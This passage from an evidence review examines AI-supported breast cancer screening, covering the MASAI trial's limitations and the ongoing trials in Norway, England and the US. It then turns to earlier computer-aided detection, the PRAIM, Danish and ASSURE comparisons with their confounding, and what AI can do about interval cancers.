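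All 16 worked at one unit in Malmö, which recalls unusually few women. With standard reading it recalled 1.9%, less than half the English rate. The gain from AI is hard to predict in a programme that recalls more women. Such a programme may already find some of the cancers that AI would add, but it also has more false alarms that low AI scores could prevent. Wethe Koch, quoted in the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2025), considered the trial solid but was unsure whether its findings would apply in Norway, because the women, screening intervals and recall rates differ. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check how the AI performed in different racial or ethnic groups.

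Every mammogram in MASAI came from one model of machine, GE's Senographe Pristina. Lång and colleagues accept that AI performance varies with technical factors, but expect this to matter less than the differences between radiologists. There is reason to doubt this, because false positives rose sharply when Schurz and colleagues applied GE thresholds to Philips images. Under MASAI's rules, a similar rise would send many more mammograms to double reading and put many more women in the group that radiologists were instructed to recall.

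The software was also four years old by the time the full detection results appeared. Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so they can run newer versions on them. This will show how well the newer versions detect the known cancers, but not how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

The gain may also shrink over time. Lång and colleagues explain that a more sensitive method can find a backlog of existing cancers when a programme first uses it, after which the detection rate falls back. MASAI's detection results cover one screening per woman, so they can't show whether a programme would still find 29% more cancers in later rounds.

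### The researchers' case for using it

Lång and colleagues argue that the trial closely resembled ordinary screening, since it excluded no eligible women and very few opted out. Radiologists still made every recall decision, which avoids the unsettled legal and ethical questions about letting software clear women by itself. AI-supported reading also addresses a shortage of breast radiologists that makes double reading hard to sustain in many countries. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities funded the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

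Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that the rate of interval cancers, the trial's primary outcome, was non-inferior with AI. They conclude that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice".

This is a strong argument for a programme that mainly wants to save radiologists' time. Such a programme only needs detection to hold steady, and the estimated gain was 29%, with a confidence interval starting at 9%. The argument is weaker for a programme with different machines or less experienced readers, and the researchers had not yet established whether the strategy was worth its cost.

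Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in it that getting started is fairly easy and that, in principle, a clinic only has to integrate the software into its existing IT systems. Services in London and Aberdeen had to reset their thresholds, which suggests that it can be harder. Lång and colleagues wrote in 2023 that programmes would need a system for monitoring the algorithm's performance.

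### Randomised trials under way

When the safety analysis came out, the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the Science Media Centre that other researchers would need to replicate the experiment many times before anyone could draw general conclusions. The closest attempt so far is in Norway. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a project with two randomised trials, both using Transpara.

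The larger trial, AIMS 1, began recruiting in November 2024. The institute gives its target as about 140,000 women, while the registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway* gives 150,000. One radiologist reads mammograms that score 1 to 7, two read the rest, and any mammogram that scores above 9.8 goes straight to a consensus meeting. Unlike in MASAI, the radiologists don't see the AI's results until that meeting. AIMS 2, with a target of about 40,000 women, is closer to MASAI because its radiologists see the AI results from the start and only high-risk mammograms get two readers. Comparing the two trials could help show how much of the benefit depends on radiologists seeing the scores, although the trials use different triage thresholds and take place in different regions.

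In AIMS 1, the software also analyses the control group's mammograms, but nobody sees the results until data collection ends. The researchers can then check whether the software would have flagged cancers that the radiologists missed, which MASAI's design did not allow.

AIMS Norway is not a fully independent replication, because its leader, Solveig Hofvind, was also one of the MASAI researchers. Women must give written consent to take part, so the participants may be less typical of screened women than those in Malmö. According to the registry entry, the main data collection was due to finish on November 30, 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

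England's EDITH trial will test several AI products. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch in November 2026. The ISRCTN registry's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, each using one product chosen at random. The trial randomises whole clinic days, so everyone who attends a centre on the same day has the same kind of reading. It compares standard double reading with replacing the second reader with AI, and with a third approach in which AI is used to decide how many people read each mammogram. The researchers are looking for at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target they based on MASAI, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000.

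One trial that did report in December 2026, ScreenTrustMRI, tested a different use of AI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Jeff Hall, 2026) reports that the software picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer, and the researchers studied the effect of giving them an MRI scan. The trial therefore provides little evidence about using AI to help read mammograms.

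In the United States, the PRISM trial will test whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms more accurately. UC Davis Health (2025) reports that the trial has a $16 million award and will cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms. UCLA Health, which is leading the trial with UC Davis, says it involves six institutions.

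## Comparisons within routine screening, from early computer aids to national programmes

MASAI tested one AI strategy at one Swedish unit, and results from the other randomised trials of AI-supported reading are not yet available. Several screening programmes started using AI without waiting for them, and researchers compared the programmes' results with and without it. These comparisons cover more women, radiologists and makes of machine than any completed trial. But the women were not randomly assigned, so differences in the results may have causes other than the software.

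American clinics adopted an earlier generation of mammography software that had done well in laboratory tests, but large comparisons in routine practice later found no benefit.

### Early computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The programs of the 1990s and 2000s looked for features that engineers specified, whereas current AI systems learn features from examples. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets.

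*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a typical laboratory experiment. Nineteen radiologists read past mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom were later diagnosed with interval cancers. They identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it. They also recalled more of the women without cancer when using CAD, 23.9% compared with 16.9%. The software marked something as suspicious on the mammograms of 73 of these 89 women.

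Insurance payments helped CAD spread. According to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

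### Results in American clinics

In 2007, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a large assessment of CAD in ordinary practice by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during that time.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
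| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Biopsies rose by a fifth, while the cancer detection rate hardly changed. The increase in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. After adjustment for differences between women, radiologists and facilities, the AUC across all 43 facilities was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

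According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for every additional woman whose cancer was found by CAD, 156 women would be recalled needlessly and 14 would have an unnecessary biopsy. Fenton called it unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before its benefits were certain.

The American College of Radiology (2007) replied that accuracy had fallen because false positives rose, not because radiologists found fewer cancers. It also argued that newer software might perform better, and that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD.

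Lehman and colleagues checked whether newer equipment and more practice had helped. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the result, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain it.

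Among these radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, which suggests that the software may have caused them to miss cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this finding comes from a subgroup. They also could not rule out that radiologists had used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

### Why the laboratory gains disappeared

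CAD produced far more false marks than correct ones. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20% and so reveals about one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, radiologists would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones. Radiologists who ignore nearly all the marks will probably ignore some correct ones too, but taking the marks seriously means recalling many more healthy women, as seems to have happened at Fenton's seven facilities.

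Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to call some visible lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them. This effect could cancel out the benefit of correct marks.

CAD was also better at finding some lesions than others. It readily marked calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of DCIS. In Lehman and colleagues' data, radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without it, but they found no more invasive cancers (2.9 per 1,000 with CAD and 3.0 without).

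### A more favourable trial in England

CAD did better in CADET II, a trial at three English screening centres. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with CAD. Of 227 cancers, double reading found 199 and single reading with CAD found 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD (3.9%) than with double reading (3.4%).

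The result doesn't contradict the American studies, because the English researchers tested whether CAD could replace a second radiologist, while the American researchers compared a radiologist using CAD with one working alone. CADET II didn't test reading by one radiologist without CAD, so it can't show how many of the 198 cancers the reader would have found without help.

Fenton responded to Lehman and colleagues' results by urging Congress to end Medicare payment for CAD. According to MDedge, a medical news site, he also argued against broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies had proved they work in practice. One of the largest such studies of mammography AI comes from Germany.

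### PRAIM in Germany

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report the results of PRAIM, which ran at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. They analysed data on 461,818 women, whose mammograms were taken on machines from five manufacturers and read by 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Vara, which makes the AI software.

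PRAIM kept Germany's double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For each one, both radiologists chose independently whether to use Vara's AI-supported viewer or their usual software. If at least one of them used the AI viewer, the woman was counted in the AI group. This group had 260,739 women, and both radiologists used the AI viewer for 107,769 of them. The control group was the 201,079 women whose radiologists both used their usual software.

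The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged one of these examinations unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

This design avoids much of what went wrong with CAD. In the laboratory experiment with 19 radiologists, CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per case. In PRAIM, radiologists saw a safety-net alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, and only after they had formed their own opinion.

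The software classed 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious. It showed alerts for only 2,233 of them, because radiologists had already flagged the rest. The radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

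Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of many, but the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have flagged some anyway. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many of those alerts had correctly identified a cancer.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The gain was similar at first and later screenings, and in women with dense and less dense breasts.

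### How much depends on the adjustment

The unadjusted results look quite different.

| | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| PPV of biopsy | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

In the raw data, the AI group had about 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls, and a smaller share of its recalled women had cancer. Adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection, makes the AI group's recall rate slightly lower than the comparison group's, and reverses the comparison for both measures of PPV. PRAIM's favourable conclusion about recalls therefore depends on whether the adjustment was right.

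The researchers had not planned this analysis. During the study, radiologists told them that the "normal" tags were influencing the choice of software. Some radiologists read all the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because annotations made in one viewer didn't display properly in another, which was awkward at consensus conferences, and because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once.

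Eisemann and colleagues call this reading-behaviour bias. It moved healthy women into the AI group and left more of the women with cancer in the control group. The software tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. Ignoring the bias would make AI look less effective at finding cancer than it was.

The bias can't explain the recall figures, however. A group with more low-risk women should have fewer recalls, but the AI group had more. The published counts can be corrected for the tags alone by giving both groups the same share of "normal" examinations. Detection is then about 23% higher with AI, but recalls are about 28% higher.

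The fall in recalls must therefore come from the other part of the adjustment, which accounts for which radiologists read each mammogram. Teams that often used AI apparently tended to recall more women with or without it. This is plausible, because recall rates vary widely between radiologists, but it means the result depends on comparing each team with itself.

### Overlap weighting and the placebo analysis

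The researchers made the adjustment with overlap weighting, which uses a propensity score, *e*, the estimated probability that a particular team would use AI for an examination with a particular tag. The method weights each examination read with AI by 1 − *e* and each one read without AI by *e*, so that both weighted groups have the same mix of teams and tags.

Suppose, for example, that a team reads 10,000 mammograms. The software tags 6,000 as normal, and none of these contains a cancer. The other 4,000 contain 64 cancers. The team uses the AI viewer for 90% of the mammograms tagged normal and half of the others, and the AI has no effect on what the team finds.

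| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 5,400 | 600 |
| Not tagged normal | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cancers found | 32 | 32 |
| Cancers per 1,000, unweighted | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| Weight if tagged normal | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight if not tagged normal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cancers per 1,000, weighted | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Without weighting, the AI appears to cut detection by about two-thirds. Weighting removes this false difference by counting each group as 540 "normal" examinations and 1,000 others. The imbalance in PRAIM was much smaller than in this example.

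This method gives very little weight to teams that almost always or almost never used AI, because they offer little basis for comparison. PRAIM's adjusted results therefore mainly describe teams that switched between the two viewers, and may not apply to a programme that requires everyone to use AI.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated several alternatives and chose the only method that removed the bias with enough statistical power. They then ran a placebo analysis, which replaced AI with an intervention that had no effect but kept the same reading behaviour. A sound method should find no benefit in this analysis, and the average difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%.

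The researchers take this as evidence that no confounding remained. The average is reassuring, but the interval is also consistent with a bias of several percentage points. A placebo analysis can test only for the kinds of bias that the researchers built into it. The "normal" tag is only a rough measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. If radiologists also chose their software based on something they saw in the images, the adjustment would not correct for it.

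Other checks support the main result. When the researchers adjusted for individual radiologists instead of teams, they estimated a 19.0% gain in detection and a 1.5% fall in recalls. Adding age, breast density and screening round to the model left the detection gain at 17.6%. The researchers have published their anonymised data and code, so others can try different adjustments.

Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the study doesn't show that AI can reduce the number of readings. The researchers estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 women whose examinations had this tag.

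### Before and after AI in Denmark

In the Capital Region of Denmark, researchers compared women screened before and after the programme introduced AI. This design avoids PRAIM's main problem, since radiologists could not choose which women to use AI for, but any other change between the two periods could affect the results.

Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), studied women aged 50 to 69 who were invited to screening every two years. Before the programme adopted AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. The programme then used AI to decide how mammograms were read and to support the radiologists.

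Ciurescu and colleagues reported that, across 118,997 screenings, the cancer detection rate rose from 6.96 to 8.24 per 1,000, an 18% increase, while recalls fell by 20%. Radiologists' workload dropped by about a third, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

Stricter recall decisions alone would normally have lowered detection as well, so either the readings became more accurate or the women were different. A difference between the women is plausible because the COVID-19 pandemic could have affected who attended in the first group and how long they had waited. Screening of that group began in October 2020, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Impact on mammography performance*.

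Lauritzen is fairly confident that programmes can introduce AI safely, but says the results depend on the reading protocol, the radiologists and how they interact with the software. In RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers*, he also calls for research on long-term outcomes and whether overdiagnosis increases.

### A deployment across four American states

Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) reported ASSURE, one of the largest American studies of AI in routine screening, in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (*Nature Health*). All of them were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth, which makes the software. They received no outside funding, and the data and code are not available to other researchers.

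The study covers 109 sites and 96 radiologists, all using tomosynthesis. One radiologist read each examination with DeepHealth's AI, which graded the examination on a four-level scale of suspicion and marked suspicious areas. If the radiologist cleared a woman whose AI score was above a set threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the case. When the specialist agreed with the AI, the original radiologist reconsidered and made the final decision. About 8% of examinations had this extra review.

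| | Before AI | With AI | Change (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 370,692 | 208,891 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.59 | 5.58 | +21.6% (12.9% to 31.0%) |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% | +5.7% (4.1% to 7.3%) |
| PPV of recall | 4.4% | 5.0% | +15.0% (7.0% to 23.7%) |

The AI workflow led to about six more recalls for each additional cancer found, far fewer than the estimated 156 women recalled needlessly for each additional diagnosis with CAD.

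The study also includes a comparison by race and ethnicity, which MASAI lacks. The detection rate rose by 20.4% in Black women and by 21.8% in both Hispanic and White women. The researchers found no sign that AI would widen existing differences in detection.

Unlike in PRAIM, adjustment didn't change the conclusions. AI was associated with 0.99 more cancers detected per 1,000 examinations before adjustment, and 1.29 more after accounting for the radiologist and the women's age, race and breast density. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure was wide, from 0.35 to 2.23.

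The period before AI ran from September 2021 to May 2022 and the period with AI from August to December 2022, so differences between seasons or years could also have affected the results. The specialist review added a second human reader for the women most likely to have a missed cancer, and practice leaders had chosen these specialists for their experience and past performance. Louis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of this review.

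In both periods, radiologists also had access to ImageChecker, a successor to the CAD product that Fenton's seven facilities used. The study therefore measures what the AI workflow adds when radiologists already have CAD.

### Does confounding explain the gains?

Ciurescu and colleagues think confounding probably explains much of the apparent benefit in non-randomised studies. They pooled five such studies, including PRAIM and the Danish comparison but not ASSURE, and obtained a detection ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.37). This is larger and more precise than their ratio of 1.13 for randomised and paired trials, a pattern they argue confounding would produce.

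The individual results give this argument less support.

| Study | Design | Role of AI | Detection ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised | Triage and support | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Paired | Replaces one of two radiologists | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
| AI-STREAM | Paired | Supports a single radiologist | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.45) |
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose | Supports double reading | 1.18 (1.06 to 1.31) |
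| Denmark | Before and after | Triage and support | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) |
| Spanish programme | Before and after | Supports double reading | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.08) |
| US tomosynthesis practice | Before and after | Supports a single radiologist | 1.65 (1.06 to 2.58) |
| US tomosynthesis sites | Sites with and without AI | Supports a single radiologist | 1.30 (0.95 to 1.79) |

MASAI is the only randomised trial in the table, and its ratio of 1.29 is higher than the non-randomised average. The average for the trials falls to 1.13 only because Ciurescu and colleagues pool MASAI with two paired studies that used AI for different tasks. One of these, ScreenTrustCAD, removed a radiologist, so a small gain is unsurprising. Ciurescu and colleagues advise against using the 1.13 figure because the trials used AI differently, so it is a poor basis for judging the other studies. Denmark used AI in much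 the same way as MASAI but reported a smaller gain.

In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use AI separately for each examination. Of the 119 radiologists, 110 contributed to the AI group and 117 to the control group, so at least 108 contributed to both. The main analysis also compares each team's results with AI to its own results without it. This reduces the concern that radiologists who chose AI may differ from those who did not. The more serious risk is that radiologists chose AI for particular kinds of mammogram, although the one such bias the researchers identified made AI look worse.

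Selective publication is a better explanation for some of the other results, since clinics that saw little change may have had less reason to publish. The Spanish programme and the US tomosynthesis practice, which were much smaller than PRAIM and the Danish study, reported gains of 54% and 65%. The two large studies both suggest a gain of about 18%.

Earlier studies of CAD also suggest that confounding does not fully explain the gains in PRAIM and ASSURE. Fenton and Lehman used similar non-randomised designs and found almost no change in the number of cancers detected. If enthusiasm for new software, growing experience or general improvements in screening reliably produced false gains, some should have appeared in those studies too. The comparison is imperfect because the software manufacturers were more closely involved in PRAIM and ASSURE, although one researcher in Fenton's study was a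 paid adviser to the CAD manufacturer and held shares in it.

A real increase in detection is therefore the most likely explanation, although its size is uncertain. The effect on recalls is less predictable. In the studies that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed, it ranged from a 21% fall in the US tomosynthesis practice to a 13% rise in the Spanish programme. They attribute this variation to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements between radiologists and AI.

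Eisemann and colleagues call for urgent efforts to bring AI into screening guidelines. PRAIM's detection results support their case, but the published results of PRAIM and ASSURE do not include interval cancers.

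## Cancers that appear between screenings

Screening is meant to prevent deaths, but the AI trials have not measured them. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite estimates that screening 1,000 women repeatedly saves about eight lives compared with no screening. Better reading of mammograms could change that number only slightly, and the change would take many years to appear. Researchers therefore use interval cancers as a substitute measure, because these are diagnosed within two or three years of a negative screening.

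Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. In the million Norwegian examinations that Hovda and colleagues studied, about 37% of invasive interval cancers were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking kind, compared with 20% of invasive cancers found at screening. Aggressive triple-negative tumours made up 14% of invasive interval cancers and 6% of invasive cancers found at screening. Counting interval cancers also has an advantage over measuring the detection rate, because overdiagnosis can raise the detection rate without reducing the number of women who develop symptoms between appointments.

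*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) calls the interval cancer rate a key indicator of a screening programme's quality. It also notes that a UK National Screening Committee review cited the lack of consistent evidence on interval cancers as a major reason for not recommending AI.

The interval cancer rate is an imperfect substitute for the death rate from breast cancer. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, studied 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Three to nine years after diagnosis, 35 of them (8%) had died of the disease or had cancer that had spread to distant organs. Most of the others may have done well even without earlier detection, and some of the fatal tumours may have grown so fast that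 finding them a few months earlier would not have helped. Fewer interval cancers should mean fewer deaths, but the interval cancer rate alone is not enough to calculate how many fewer. The rate also ranges from 0.8 to 3.0 per 1,000 women among programmes that screen every two years, which makes results from different programmes hard to compare.

### Missed, barely visible and new cancers

After an interval cancer, radiologists can recheck the woman's last screening mammogram at the place where the tumour appeared. They usually sort the cancers into three types. A false negative was clear enough to justify a recall, but the original readers missed or misjudged it. A cancer with minimal signs is visible in hindsight, but so faintly that clearing the woman was reasonable. A true negative is not visible, either because the tumour had not yet formed or because normal tissue hid it.

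| Review | Interval cancers | Missed | Minimal signs | Nothing visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues, Sweden | 429 | 13% | 26% | 61% |
| Moshina and colleagues, Norway | 46 | 17% | 41% | 41% |
| Subelack and colleagues, Switzerland | 119 | 31% | Not separated | 69% |

The Norwegian figures come from Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. They cite a systematic review in which the share of missed cancers ranged from 4% to 40%, depending partly on how the radiologists did the review. A radiologist who knows that every woman in the set developed cancer, and where, will see more signs of it than someone reading in an ordinary session. To reduce this hindsight bias, Subelack and colleagues mixed in 90 normal mammograms and did not tell the reviewers where the tumours were. They classed a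 cancer as "missed" if the reviewers, meeting together, would have ordered further tests.

Better reading of mammograms could help with only some of these cancers. Lång and colleagues describe a 57-year-old woman whom two radiologists had cleared at two successive screenings, although a mass had grown between the first and the second. Transpara gave the second mammogram its highest risk score and marked the mass. Fourteen months later she had a 12-centimetre triple-negative tumour that had spread. Another woman, aged 56, had a mammogram on which reviewers could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight, and the software did not mark the area where it later appeared. Sixteen months later she had a 27-millimetre triple-negative tumour.

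Many of the invisible cancers are probably hidden by dense tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. In the Swedish series, 82% of the women with true negatives had dense breasts. Others probably developed after the screening. In the Norwegian review, 17 of the 19 true negatives were diagnosed more than a year after screening.

### What past records predicted

Lång and colleagues ran Transpara on the last screening mammogram of each of the 429 women. It gave 143 of the mammograms the top score of 10. The reviewing radiologists could see at least a faint sign of the cancer in 96 of those 143, and the software had marked the correct location in 83 of the 96. The researchers counted those 83 as cancers that AI might have helped radiologists find, a potential 19.3% reduction in interval cancers.

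About one in ten screened women gets a score of 10, but the Swedish programme recalled about 3%. With the threshold set to flag 4% of women, the potential fall in cancers between screenings was 11.2%, and at 1% it was 4.7%. Lång and colleagues called their result a theoretical estimate and did not propose recalling every woman with a high score. One of them was affiliated with ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara.

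Hovda and colleagues tested a different product, Vara, on 1,812 Norwegian interval cancers. It placed 344 of them (19.0%) among the 3% of examinations with the highest scores. This share is similar to the Swedish figure despite a much stricter threshold, but the Norwegian study used a looser definition of a flagged cancer. The researchers had no information about which part of the images had raised the score, so they counted a cancer as flagged even if the software had responded to harmless tissue in the other breast.

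In the English data from Kelly and colleagues, Google's system flagged 25.0% of 336 interval cancers. It picked the correct breast in 88.0% of the flagged cases but the exact lesion in only 58.1%. The system therefore seems to have both flagged and located about 14.5% of the interval cancers (58.1% of 25.0%), although the researchers had lesion locations from only two of the five services.

| Study | Women flagged by AI | Interval cancers flagged | Flagged in the right place |
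|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | About 10% | 33.3% | 19.3%, counting only visible cancers |
| Hovda and colleagues | 10% | 38.2% | Not recorded |
| Hovda and colleagues | 3% | 19.0% | Not recorded |
| Kelly and colleagues | 6.5% | 25.0% | About 14.5% |

Moshina and colleagues used a newer version of Transpara on tomosynthesis images. When any score from 8 to 10 was counted, the software located 16 of 46 interval cancers (35%). Only ten (22% of the 46) were also visible enough that a radiologist might have acted on the mark. The percentages are rough because there were so few cancers, but they suggest that newer software and tomosynthesis have not much changed the share of interval cancers that AI can find.

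The cancers that AI could flag may also be the less dangerous ones. In Norway, 25% of the invasive interval cancers in the top 3% of scores were grade 3, compared with 39% of those in the lowest 70%. Triple-negative tumours made up 7% and 19% of these groups. A fast-growing tumour may not have been there when the woman had her mammogram. The Swedish series is a little more encouraging. Of the 35 cancers with the worst outcomes, 8 (23%) were visible in hindsight and correctly marked by AI, but the confidence interval is wide (12% to 39%).

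### Why a flag does not prevent a cancer

A flag in the right place helps only if the radiologists act on it. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists did not always recall women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. A radiologist's own suspicion often doesn't lead to a recall either. For 60 of the Norwegian interval cancers in the top 3% of scores, one radiologist had chosen "probably benign", the lowest rating that leads to a discussion, and the other had chosen "negative". In 52 of these cases, the woman was not recalled.

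A recall may not find the cancer either. Of the 37 potentially missed cancers in the Swiss review, 15 were in women who had already had further tests after that screening, including some biopsies, without being diagnosed with cancer. An AI flag would have sent these women to the same clinic for much the same tests.

In the Norwegian records, the examinations with the top 1% of AI scores included 147 interval cancers. Radiologists had already discussed 51 of these at a consensus meeting, and had recalled and cleared 21 of the 51 women. The AI alone had picked out the other 96, about 5% of all interval cancers. Sending the whole top 1% to consensus would have raised the share of examinations discussed from 8.8% to 9.2%. Across a million examinations, that is roughly 4,000 more discussions, or about 40 for each of the 96 cancers. Even after a discussion, the meeting might not have recalled the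 woman, or the clinic might not have found a tumour.

These studies also count only the interval cancers that AI might have caught at screening. Replacing a radiologist with AI may add others, because some women whose cancers the second reader would have caught will get a normal result. Radiologists could also miss more cancers if a low AI score makes them less suspicious of a mammogram. Only a trial that compares separate groups, screened with and without AI, can show the net effect.

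### Interval cancers in MASAI

The primary outcome of MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, was the rate of interval cancers, including any diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (95% confidence interval, 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more). The table shows the main result from Gommers and colleagues. The ratios in its last three rows were calculated from the published counts and are not from the trial's paper.

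| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio of rates (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) |
| Large (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.21) |
| Aggressive (not luminal A) | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49 to 1.08) |

MASAI aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the trial passed narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed that limit past 20%. The result is still useful for a programme short of radiologists, because the trial removed the second reader for most women, and the main risk of doing so was a large rise in interval cancers.

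The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41).

Much of the coverage reported a fall in interval cancers as fact. Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which accurately describes the counts (82 against 93) but is easy to mistake for an effect of the software. Science Media Centre Spain wrote that AI-assisted screening had achieved a 12% reduction. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* also said that it reduces interval cancers by 12%. The headline is wrong, because a cancer found at screening is by definition not an interval cancer.

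ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) based its headline on the counts by type of tumour. Gommers and colleagues presented these counts as descriptive, meaning they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, and all three confidence intervals in the table include the possibility of no difference. The three rows also overlap, because a large triple-negative tumour appears in each of them, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

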